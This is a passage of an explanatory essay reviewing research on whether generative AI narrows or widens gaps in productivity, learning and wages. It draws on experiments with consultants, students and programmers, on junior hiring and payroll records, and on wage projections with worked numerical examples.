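Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of users who save time, which is about 67 per cent among high school graduates and 80 per cent among those with a graduate degree. If high school graduates used AI at the same rate as those with a graduate degree, and 67 per cent of users still saved time, 49 per cent of all high school graduates would save time instead of 20. The gap of 39 percentage points would shrink to about 10, so differences in use account for roughly three-quarters of it. This probably overstates what wider use would achieve, because many non-users have jobs in which AI is of little help.

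Lazer and colleagues found that 8 per cent of workers accounted for half of the hours saved with AI. Their figures rely on people's own estimates and on volunteers from online panels. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but people who volunteer for online surveys may well use AI more than average.

Even among people who use AI, the more educated are more likely to say it makes them more productive. *Who benefits from AI?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports Census Bureau figures on Americans who had used AI. Of those with a bachelor's degree, 52 per cent said it made them more productive, compared with 31 per cent of those with only a high school diploma. In the Argentine experiment, by contrast, the less educated gained more. The results may differ because everyone in the experiment did the same written exercise, while people in the survey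 may have had different tasks in mind, such as legal research or stocking shelves. People may also misjudge their own productivity.

### Equal tools and unequal use

A tool can narrow the gap among its users and still widen it across the workforce if the people who would gain least use it most. The taxi app in Yokohama had almost no effect because drivers rarely turned it on.

Suppose more educated workers produce an average of 150 units a week and less educated workers 100. Using AI raises output by 15 per cent for the more educated and 30 per cent for the less educated. The last row of the table uses the monthly usage rates that Lazer and colleagues found among workers with a graduate degree and among high school graduates.

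| | More educated | Less educated | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 150 | 100 | 50 | 1.50 |
| Everybody uses AI | 172.5 | 130 | 42.5 | 1.33 |
| 74 per cent of the more educated and 30 per cent of the less educated use AI | 166.7 | 109 | 57.7 | 1.53 |

If everybody uses the tool, both gaps narrow. With the unequal rates, both end up wider than they were before the tool existed, although it helps each less educated user twice as much in percentage terms. The relative gap narrows only if

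u_L × g_L > u_H × g_H

where u is the share of each group that uses AI, g is the percentage gain to each user, and L and H stand for the less and more educated. In this example, at least 37 per cent of the less educated would have to use AI just to keep the relative gap at 1.5.

The gains in the example are invented, and an experiment that gives everybody the same tool can't show how often each group would choose to use it. But the calculation suggests that, with a modest rise in use among the less educated, AI could narrow the gap instead of widening it. Use at work is still growing. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of American employees told Gallup in the second quarter that their organisation had adopted AI, up from 41 per cent in the first. The less educated would take longer to catch up if adoption spread mainly through offices.

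AI can also favour experienced workers. On GitHub, beginners used AI more than experienced programmers but could not turn its code into more finished work, so equalising use would not have closed the gap between them.

Training might help workers save time with AI. Among AI users surveyed by Lazer and colleagues, 83 per cent of those whose employer had trained them said they saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. Employers may choose to train the people with the most to gain, so training may not account for the whole difference.

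Workers don't necessarily keep the time they save with AI. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 per cent of workers said their employer had come to expect more work from them since it became available, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people used it. If employers raise their targets to match the faster workers, someone who doesn't use AI could fall behind even if they produce as much as before.

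## Tests of ability after the AI is taken away

Most of the evidence on AI so far measures what people produce while they have it. To find out whether AI changes the ability gap, researchers randomly assign people to do the same work or studying with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. If the AI users score lower, they may have learned less from the exercise rather than lost skill they already had.

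The Argentine experiment ended with a test taken without the AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, but the questions covered a problem they had just worked on. Most other studies test people on new problems.

### An exoskeleton for consultants

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave staff at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks that the firm would normally leave to specialists. Of the 573 consultants who began the experiment, about half had GPT-4 and 20 minutes' training in using it. The others had similar training in Stack Overflow, the website where programmers look up answers, and other public resources. Each consultant had two tasks, such as cleaning data with Python code or predicting football results, and 90 minutes for each. The researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT would get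 wrong without human help.

Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on the coding task, 20 on a statistics task and 17 on the prediction task. They still fell short of the firm's own data scientists, who did the same work without AI. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that people with the least coding experience gained the most on coding and statistics, so the performance gap narrowed, as it did in most of the other experiments.

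Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including the probability of getting three heads in a row and how to filter rows of data in Python. The consultants who had worked with ChatGPT did no better than the control group. Wiles and her colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that lets a person lift more than usual only while wearing it. In Fortune (2024), they described the consultants as "augmented" but not genuinely "reskilled".

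The test had only five questions, and three hours is little time to learn data science by any method. The control group spent the same three hours on the same tasks, so equal scores could mean that both groups learned something. The main results compare the two groups' overall unaided scores, so they do not show whether beginners retained more or less than competent coders.

After working with ChatGPT, the consultants did become worse at judging what it could do. When shown four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, such as splitting a bill between people who had ordered items at different prices, they put its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. This overconfidence could hurt their work even while they have the AI.

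### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place over four 90-minute sessions at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which used guidance from teachers and gave hints without giving away the answer. A control group practised without AI.

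GPT Base raised students' grades on mathematics practice problems by 48 per cent, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. When the students later took an exam without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, who had practised alone. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group. GPT Tutor's large gain in practice grades therefore did not carry over to the exam. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether weaker students lost more than stronger ones.

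Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that using AI hurt people's unaided performance after a session of about 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments. The second is the most reliable, because everyone first took a test of three easy fraction problems. The 585 people in the analysis then worked through 11 more problems, most of them harder. About half had a GPT-5 chat assistant that already had the solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone tried three more problems. The control group solved 77 per cent of them and the AI group 71 per cent.

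The gap was wider in the other two experiments, at 74 against 57 per cent on fractions and 89 against 76 per cent on reading comprehension. The fractions gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and the assistant helped some weak participants solve enough to stay in.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget how to multiply fractions. The control group did better because they had more practice and because some of the AI group had stopped trying. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8 per cent of the final questions, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. Nobody's pay depended on their answers, so people with something at stake might have tried harder.

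In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The few who did not use the assistant solved 89 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that these groups had done about equally well on the opening test. But that test had three easy problems, which are a poor measure of skill at hard ones, and the non-users may well have already been better at fractions.

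Liu and colleagues suspect that students with fewer academic resources are the most vulnerable, but their main analysis does not compare weaker with stronger participants.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

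The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points (about 0.74 standard deviations) lower on the 27-point quiz than those who had not. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and learned from fixing them.

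Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time, minutes | Quiz score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
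| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69 per cent. The overall results imply that programmers without AI averaged roughly two-thirds. The people who used AI to understand Trio therefore learned about as much as those who had no AI, and the other AI users learned much less. The groups are small and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been people who learn better anyway.

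Programmers without AI did better on average at every level of experience. But only four of the 52 had three years' experience or less, which is too few to show whether novices lose more than experts.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI, a problem that affects all such research. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. For the main study they recruited through a different platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues asked people online not to use AI on the final problems. Cheating by the control group would make AI look more harmful than it is, and cheating by the AI group would make it look less harmful.

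### Trials in which unaided scores rose

AI can also teach. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which secondary school students used a GPT-4 chatbot to study English, with guidance from teachers, in twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. Students who took part scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final assessment. The programme gave them 18 extra hours of supervised study as well as a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

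A trial in Sierra Leone comes closer to isolating the effect of AI because the AI lessons replaced ordinary lessons instead of adding to them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes to either normal teaching or using Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, the classes with AI scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. In the AI lessons, students worked in pairs towards goals their teacher had set, so the trial changed how lessons were taught as well as adding software.

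Guidance made a large difference in another trial from the same paper, in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those given a structured method for questioning the AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students with only lecture slides, while those who used the same AI without the method scored only 0.09 higher. In British secondary schools, an AI tutor supervised by human tutors helped students correct their mistakes as well as human tutors alone did, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

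Other trials have found no effect on learning. In the largest one in American classrooms, covering 6,997 students aged roughly 11 to 14, an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations slowed students' practice and did not improve their overall learning. That result comes from a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, who found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected on AI in schools could show cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently.

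Withholding answers is not a reliable rule either, though it seemed to protect the Turkish students. In one of the newer studies in the review, 199 American college students practised with GPT-5, and those who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. A clear explanation straight after an attempt may teach more than a string of hints, but students probably learn little from an answer they paste in without reading.

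### Stronger and weaker learners

Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality in education, though a few of the studies they summarise compare students by what they knew beforehand.

| Study | Use of AI | Average effect without AI | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, mathematics | Guided lessons in pairs | +0.26 SD | Students who were already stronger |
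| Taiwan, Python course | AI tutor, with practice problems chosen to suit each student | +0.15 SD over the same tutor with a fixed order of problems | Beginners and students at lower-ranked schools |
| Germany and the Netherlands, Python | Unrestricted ChatGPT | None overall | Students with more prior knowledge |
| United States, machine learning | ChatGPT for three days' study | Positive | No difference by grades or prior knowledge, but people better at working with AI gained more |

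The results are mixed. In Sierra Leone, both strong and weak students could have improved while the ability gap between them widened. The Taiwanese result offers the most hope that AI will narrow gaps in ability, but both groups there had an AI tutor. The weaker students benefited because the software picked problems at the right level for them, as a good teacher with few enough pupils would. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT had to make that choice themselves, and those who knew least fell further behind.

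AI can also affect students through their teachers. Walker and colleagues describe an American trial in which AI suggested to tutors what to say next during online lessons. Students learned more, especially those of weaker and less experienced tutors. In Turkey, however, a general AI assistant for teachers lowered test scores among the students of weaker teachers. The Turkish teachers used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they changed little. The difference in results may be due to the tools, since the American tutors received suggestions that imitated an expert's and fitted that point in the lesson, while the Turkish teachers had to judge the quality of the materials themselves.

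Weaker learners may also lose more because they hand over more of the work to AI. In Argentina, less educated people were more likely to paste in the assistant's text unchanged. Suppose that 80 per cent of weak students and 40 per cent of strong ones use AI mainly for answers, and that doing so lowers their scores on a later test by 12 percentage points, the difference between the answer-seekers and the control group in the fractions experiment. Weak students would lose 9.6 points on average and strong ones 4.8, so the gap between them would grow by almost 5 points even though AI did the same harm to everyone who used it this way. The shares are invented, and nobody has measured them alongside unaided scores in a trial large enough to test the idea.

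### A forklift that can explain itself

Operating a forklift, however carefully, does not make someone able to carry heavier boxes. AI can either do a task for people or teach them to do it, and in the quiz on Trio these two uses led to very different scores. The nearest physical equivalent would be a machine that could either lift a box or coach a worker to lift it. A warehouse would have little reason to pay for the coaching, and a tired worker would seldom ask for it.

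It therefore matters how people use AI when nobody is guiding them, and some of the best evidence comes from an American mathematics website. Researchers compared text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. Walker and colleagues report that after ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. That would take a student from 75 per cent correct to about 69 per cent. The comparison was not randomised, but it covers 3.2 million answers by students who were free to use AI or not.

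Most of this research concerns people learning something new. It doesn't directly address whether AI erodes skills that people already have, as Harold James thinks machines weakened workers' bodies. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence of deskilling, including a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, as largely correlational. Lasting effects on learning are almost as uncertain. In one Brazilian trial, students who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later, but they had also spent only 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 for the other group.

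Even people who never expect to work without AI need unaided ability to check what it produces. In the two-task example from Benzell and Myers's model, a drafting machine reduced the gap from 4.24 to 2.83, assuming the weak worker's checking skill stayed at 2. If that worker had relied on the machine from the start and reached a checking skill of only 1, the gap would be 3.66, and more than half of the reduction would be lost.

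## Job records and wage projections

Suppose a law firm needs 120 memos a month and each junior lawyer writes 10, so it employs 12 juniors. An AI assistant then raises each junior's output to 15. An experiment would show a 50 per cent gain in output per junior, but the firm now needs only eight juniors to write the same 120 memos. It would need all 12 only if cheaper memos raised demand to 180 a month.

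Lichtinger and his co-author Seyed Hosseini think AI may affect inequality most through decisions not to hire, which experiments can't record. They also argue that juniors are the most vulnerable because their tasks tend to be more routine. For example, a junior analyst cleans data, while a senior one interprets the results. Economists call a job exposed to AI if a language model could do many of its tasks or speed them up considerably. By that measure, the claim about juniors is doubtful, since *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings, found that senior positions were more exposed on average. But the measure doesn't distinguish between help and replacement, so a senior lawyer whom AI helps and a junior one whom it replaces both count as exposed.

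### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) combines LinkedIn résumés with job postings from 281,111 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters were 3.7 per cent of the firms but had 16 per cent of the jobs.

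From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed a similar path at adopters and other firms. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. The fall in junior employment came mostly from reduced hiring, and the juniors already at the adopters became less likely to leave.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of firm-wide events such as a lost contract. They again found a fall of about 9 per cent. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, but juniors at adopting firms had not been unusually sensitive to them in the past. The comparison can't rule out that some firms had already planned to manage with fewer juniors and hired an AI specialist as part of that plan.

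After ChatGPT appeared, firms that adopted AI dropped AI-exposed tasks from their advertisements for juniors but not from those for seniors. Tasks that seniors had usually done did not move into junior posts. The experiments seem to imply that juniors with AI could take on harder work, but these firms don't appear to have given it to them.

The timing is odd, though, because the fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers held back on hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. If employers overestimated AI, the fall may be temporary.

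Juniors from mid-ranking universities lost the most, while those from the most and least prestigious ones lost less.

### Payroll records by age

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

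The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs rose by about 10 per cent, and there was no sign of widespread job loss. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, as it did at the AI-adopting firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, and was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Wage statistics cover only people who have jobs, so graduates who cannot find work do not widen the measured pay gap.

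Several other explanations for the shortfall don't hold up well. It persists when technology firms or computing occupations are excluded, and after allowing for higher interest rates. Leigh cites research that attributes the shortfall to working from home, which makes new recruits harder to train and supervise. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell only from about 18 percentage points to 15.

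Education is a more serious problem because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. This makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap from 18 points to 9 in one sample and from 19 to 6 in another, and the 6-point gap could be due to chance. However, exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers, which disrupted university teaching would not explain.

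The payroll data may also overstate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large census survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early warnings, not as estimates of what AI caused.

### The same jobs in earlier downturns

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether this pattern was new. They used official records from private employers in 21 states to compare the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. The table converts their results into percentage changes in employment. The shortfall for each period is how much young workers' employment fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, minus the same figure for older workers.

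| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10 | −23 | −13 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6 | −9 | +9 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7 | −7 | +2 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6 | −10 | +7 |
| Shortfall of young workers in exposed industries | 15 | 18 | 16 |

The industries that AI could now affect most also lost young workers in two recessions long before ChatGPT, so a shortfall of 16 per cent could have causes other than AI. But there was no recession this time, and in 30 comparison periods outside the 2008–09 recession, the equivalent change was nearly always between a fall of 8 per cent and a rise of 9 per cent. Older workers in exposed industries also seem to have kept their jobs this time, whereas their employment weakened in both earlier recessions.

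Meng and Chen then randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector. About 12 per cent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one, so something else about those sectors could explain much of the gap.

They also found that the claim about reduced hiring depends on which hires one counts. Someone who starts in April and leaves in May is both a hire and a departure, but is not on the payroll at the end of either March or June. Hiring accounts for only about a fifth of the net change in the flow of workers if the count includes such people, but more than three-fifths if it includes only recruits still there at the end of the quarter. Government totals can't show whether employers offered fewer first jobs or young recruits left sooner.

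The American household survey behind the official unemployment figures gives weaker support. It showed no clear shortfall until mid-2025, then one of about 12 per cent from July 2025 to September 2026. That shortfall shrinks to about 2 per cent, indistinguishable from zero, when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

### Denmark and Australia

Unlike Meng and Chen, the Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard could see which employers used AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and jobs up to December 2024. They compared people who had started using AI chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

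AI made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said the tools saved them a lot of time. Early-career employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so strict employment law does not explain the difference from the United States.

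The comparison between Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not is strong evidence against the idea that young Danes lost jobs because their own employers had adopted chatbots by 2024. It cannot rule out an effect on both groups, such as every firm in an occupation recruiting less because it expected better AI, or pay falling for users and non-users alike. About 40 per cent of workers whose employers did nothing to encourage chatbots had still used them on the job, so the two groups of workplaces differed less than their policies suggest.

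The American and Danish studies define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted firms that had advertised for staff to integrate AI, while the Danish study counted workplaces that merely encouraged people to use a chatbot. The American firms may therefore have been reorganising work more deeply. The Danish records also end before the American shortfall grew to 19 per cent.

Sweden's experience is closer to the American results. ProMarket reports that Swedish employers with high AI exposure are laying off few juniors but not replacing those who leave. Swedish law generally requires employers to lay off their newest recruits first, but that doesn't explain why recruitment slowed most where AI exposure was highest.

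In *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) made a simpler comparison between occupations with more and less exposure to AI. It reported that employment among young workers and graduates has mostly held up, though occupations more open to automation have grown more slowly since ChatGPT appeared. DEWR calls these results "suggestive, not definitive". They make a large upheaval before February 2026 very unlikely, but a shortfall among the youngest workers in a few occupations would be harder to detect because young workers are a small share of each occupation.

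People who use AI may also benefit from changing jobs. The Danish chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations, especially into IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. They were too few to raise average earnings, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a new job. But these are the moves to expect if AI gives people expertise they would otherwise need years to acquire.

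### Pay in Beijing and Britain

The largest reported effect on pay comes from *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024. It measured how exposed each neighbourhood's jobs were to AI in 2018 and tracked the pay employers advertised there. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by about 13 or 14 per cent for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

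The gap narrowed mainly because pay fell at the top, while pay in the least exposed neighbourhoods held fairly steady. He and colleagues suggest that pay fell because AI made skilled tasks easier while educated workers kept crowding into the same districts. Other evidence for this explanation is weak. Pay seemed to fall more in better-educated neighbourhoods after ChatGPT arrived, but the difference could be due to chance.

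The estimate allows for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and the property slump, but pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had already begun to fall after 2021. The effect also weakened, from about 17.5 per cent in 2023 to roughly 10 per cent in 2024, and the later figure could be due to chance. Advertisements cover only new posts, so a neighbourhood's average also falls if its employers shift to advertising lower-paid jobs. These results don't necessarily contradict the Danish ones, because AI could lower the pay on offer to everyone in an occupation, whether or not they use chatbots.

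In Britain, by contrast, workers who regularly used AI earned more, according to *Can AI help close the UK pay gap?* (Schulz, Valizade and colleagues, 2025), which combined nationally representative data on employers and employees. The pay difference associated with frequent use was particularly large among less qualified workers. In workplaces that consulted staff about pay or negotiated with them, the least qualified had the largest gains.

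This could mean that AI narrows the pay gap when workers have some bargaining power, or that AI users already had better jobs, as in Gallup's American survey. Schulz and colleagues controlled for occupation, education and age, but people with the same job title can do quite different work. They also matched workers to workplaces of the same size, industry and region, not to their actual employers, so the data can't show whether a worker's pay rose after their employer introduced AI.

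### When more people qualify for a job

The Beijing results raise the possibility that AI narrows pay gaps by making expertise less scarce. Suppose an economy has 100 tax advisers earning £72,000 each and 400 clerks earning £30,000 each. The clerks can't become advisers because the training takes years. AI then makes the work easier to learn, and 44 clerks become advisers.

Pay follows a formula similar to the one for the race between education and technology:

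w is proportional to A^(1 − 1/σ) × L^(−1/σ)

where w is pay in the occupation, L is the number of workers, A is how much each produces and σ measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Suppose σ is 2 for both occupations. With 44 per cent more advisers, pay falls by a factor of √1.44, or 1.2. Clerks' pay rises because there are fewer clerks. The last column adds a 44 per cent rise in each adviser's output.

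| | Before | More people qualify | More people qualify and advisers produce more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax advisers | 100 at £72,000 | 144 at £60,000 | 144 at £72,000 |
| Clerks | 400 at £30,000 | 356 at £31,800 | 356 at £31,800 |
| Absolute gap | £42,000 | £28,200 | £40,200 |
| Relative gap | 2.40 | 1.89 | 2.26 |

When more people qualify, the absolute gap shrinks by £13,800, because the original advisers each lose £12,000 in pay and clerks gain only £1,800. Average pay across all 500 workers still rises by about 4 per cent, because the 44 who moved have doubled their earnings. The advisers' customers also pay less.

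If AI also makes advisers more productive, the two effects on their pay cancel out and most of the gap returns. As in the race between education and technology, this happens only if σ is above 1, which here means that customers spend more in total on tax advice as it gets cheaper.

### Two projections of wage inequality

Economists have used models of the whole labour market to estimate which force will be stronger. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) distinguishes between AI automating a task, making everyone faster at it, and simplifying it so that it requires less skill. Suppose a task requires a skill of 10, and workers produce in proportion to how much of the requirement they meet. Someone with a skill of 5 produces half as much as someone with 10. Doubling everyone's speed leaves that ratio unchanged, but halving the requirement lets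 both produce the same amount.

Althoff and Reichardt's full model includes five kinds of skill that workers build up on the job. They estimated it from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979, and used several language models to rate how AI might change each task. In their moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 per cent. A ratio of 5, for example, would fall to 3.8.

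Almost all the narrowing comes from simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they could not do before. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. Workers also learn less from doing easier tasks, so average skill declines. AI would then narrow the pay gap partly by giving everyone less reason to develop abilities that used to raise their pay.

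These figures assume that everybody adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt accounted for less skilled workers finding AI harder to adopt, the ratio fell by 15 per cent instead of 24, and the average wage gain dropped from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Unequal adoption therefore reduces the equalising effect much less than it reduces the average wage gain.

The other projection comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger's work on entry barriers. They asked language models to rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without an AI assistant, and estimated how many more people would qualify for each occupation. They separately estimated how much time AI would save in each occupation.

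The time AI saves rises with an occupation's level of expertise until near the top. The number of newly qualified people also rises with expertise, but drops sharply for the most expert occupations because few workers are close to qualifying for them. Even if a surgeon's job became somewhat easier, nearly everyone would still be unable to do it. In the model, the top occupations gain from higher productivity without facing much new competition. Upper-middle occupations also become more productive, but their workers become less scarce. Low-paid workers gain because some of their colleagues move up. Overall, pay inequality between occupations rises.

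In a second version of the model, Hosseini and Lichtinger considered only the lower barriers and allowed for the time people need to retrain. Inequality between occupations then fell by about 9 per cent in the long run, and roughly four-fifths of that fall came in the first nine years. This estimate leaves out the productivity gains that widen the gap, so it is not a forecast of AI's total effect.

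The two projections differ partly because they measure different things. Althoff and Reichardt look at the wages of individuals, and in their model simplifying work can narrow the wage gap between two people in the same job. Hosseini and Lichtinger look only at differences between occupations. Making people faster has little effect on inequality in Althoff and Reichardt's model, while in Hosseini and Lichtinger's it favours expert occupations enough to outweigh the lower barriers. The main question is whether AI will bring many people close to qualifying for the best-paid work, or only for the work just below it.

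Both rely on language models' judgements about how AI will change tasks, which nobody can check in advance. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite one encouraging test, a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation was likely to leave the more expert tasks to people, and did not rise where automation was likely to take over those tasks. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts this pattern, but the study covers pay for new posts in existing occupations and does not show how many people will retrain for better ones.

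## Models of machines that outperform everyone at thinking

A crane lifts far more than the strongest person can, so labourers' strength hardly matters on a building site. AI does not yet outperform everyone at most kinds of thinking, and people usually still do part of the job. In Benzell and Myers's two-task model, the better worker regains a lead once everyone has a good drafting machine, because only people can check the drafts. If AI also checked drafts better than anyone, that lead would disappear.

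### Choosing experiments and finding proofs

Two results from autumn 2026 suggest that AI is close to this point in some very demanding mental work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The experts and the models decided only which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill gave nobody an advantage.

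The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

These problems suited AI because a computer could score each solution quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an older model's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was real or noise. None of the 540 model solutions the researchers classified contained a truly new component, and neither did the experts' solutions. The test didn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving.

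The other result comes from theoretical computer science. A minimum spanning tree is a layout that connects a set of points, such as towns, using as little cable as possible. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method of finding one that never relies on chance and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method in November. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem.

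### A ceiling on wages

Suppose that 50 cents' worth of computing can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work just as well as the bookkeeper. An employer who pays $20 an hour can save $19.50 by switching. As other employers do the same, bookkeepers who want to keep their jobs have to accept less. If companies can keep adding computing without its price rising, the wage can't stay above 50 cents for long, because employers would still save money by replacing bookkeepers. The wage needn't fall to zero, because an hour of a bookkeeper's work still saves the employer 50 cents' worth of computing.

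Jaffe and Sherburn's costs give a rough idea of such a ceiling in practice. They valued the experts' time at $119 an hour, but an expert would have had to work for less than $4 an hour to match the AI's cost per attempt. This comparison covers only designing experiments for problems with a clear score, and employers also pay researchers for much other work.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends the idea to a whole economy. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work if it has enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In the long run, the wage of a person with skill s is at most

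w(s) = A × C(s)

where C(s) is the computing needed to replace that person in the most computationally demanding work they can do, and A is what a unit of computing adds to output.

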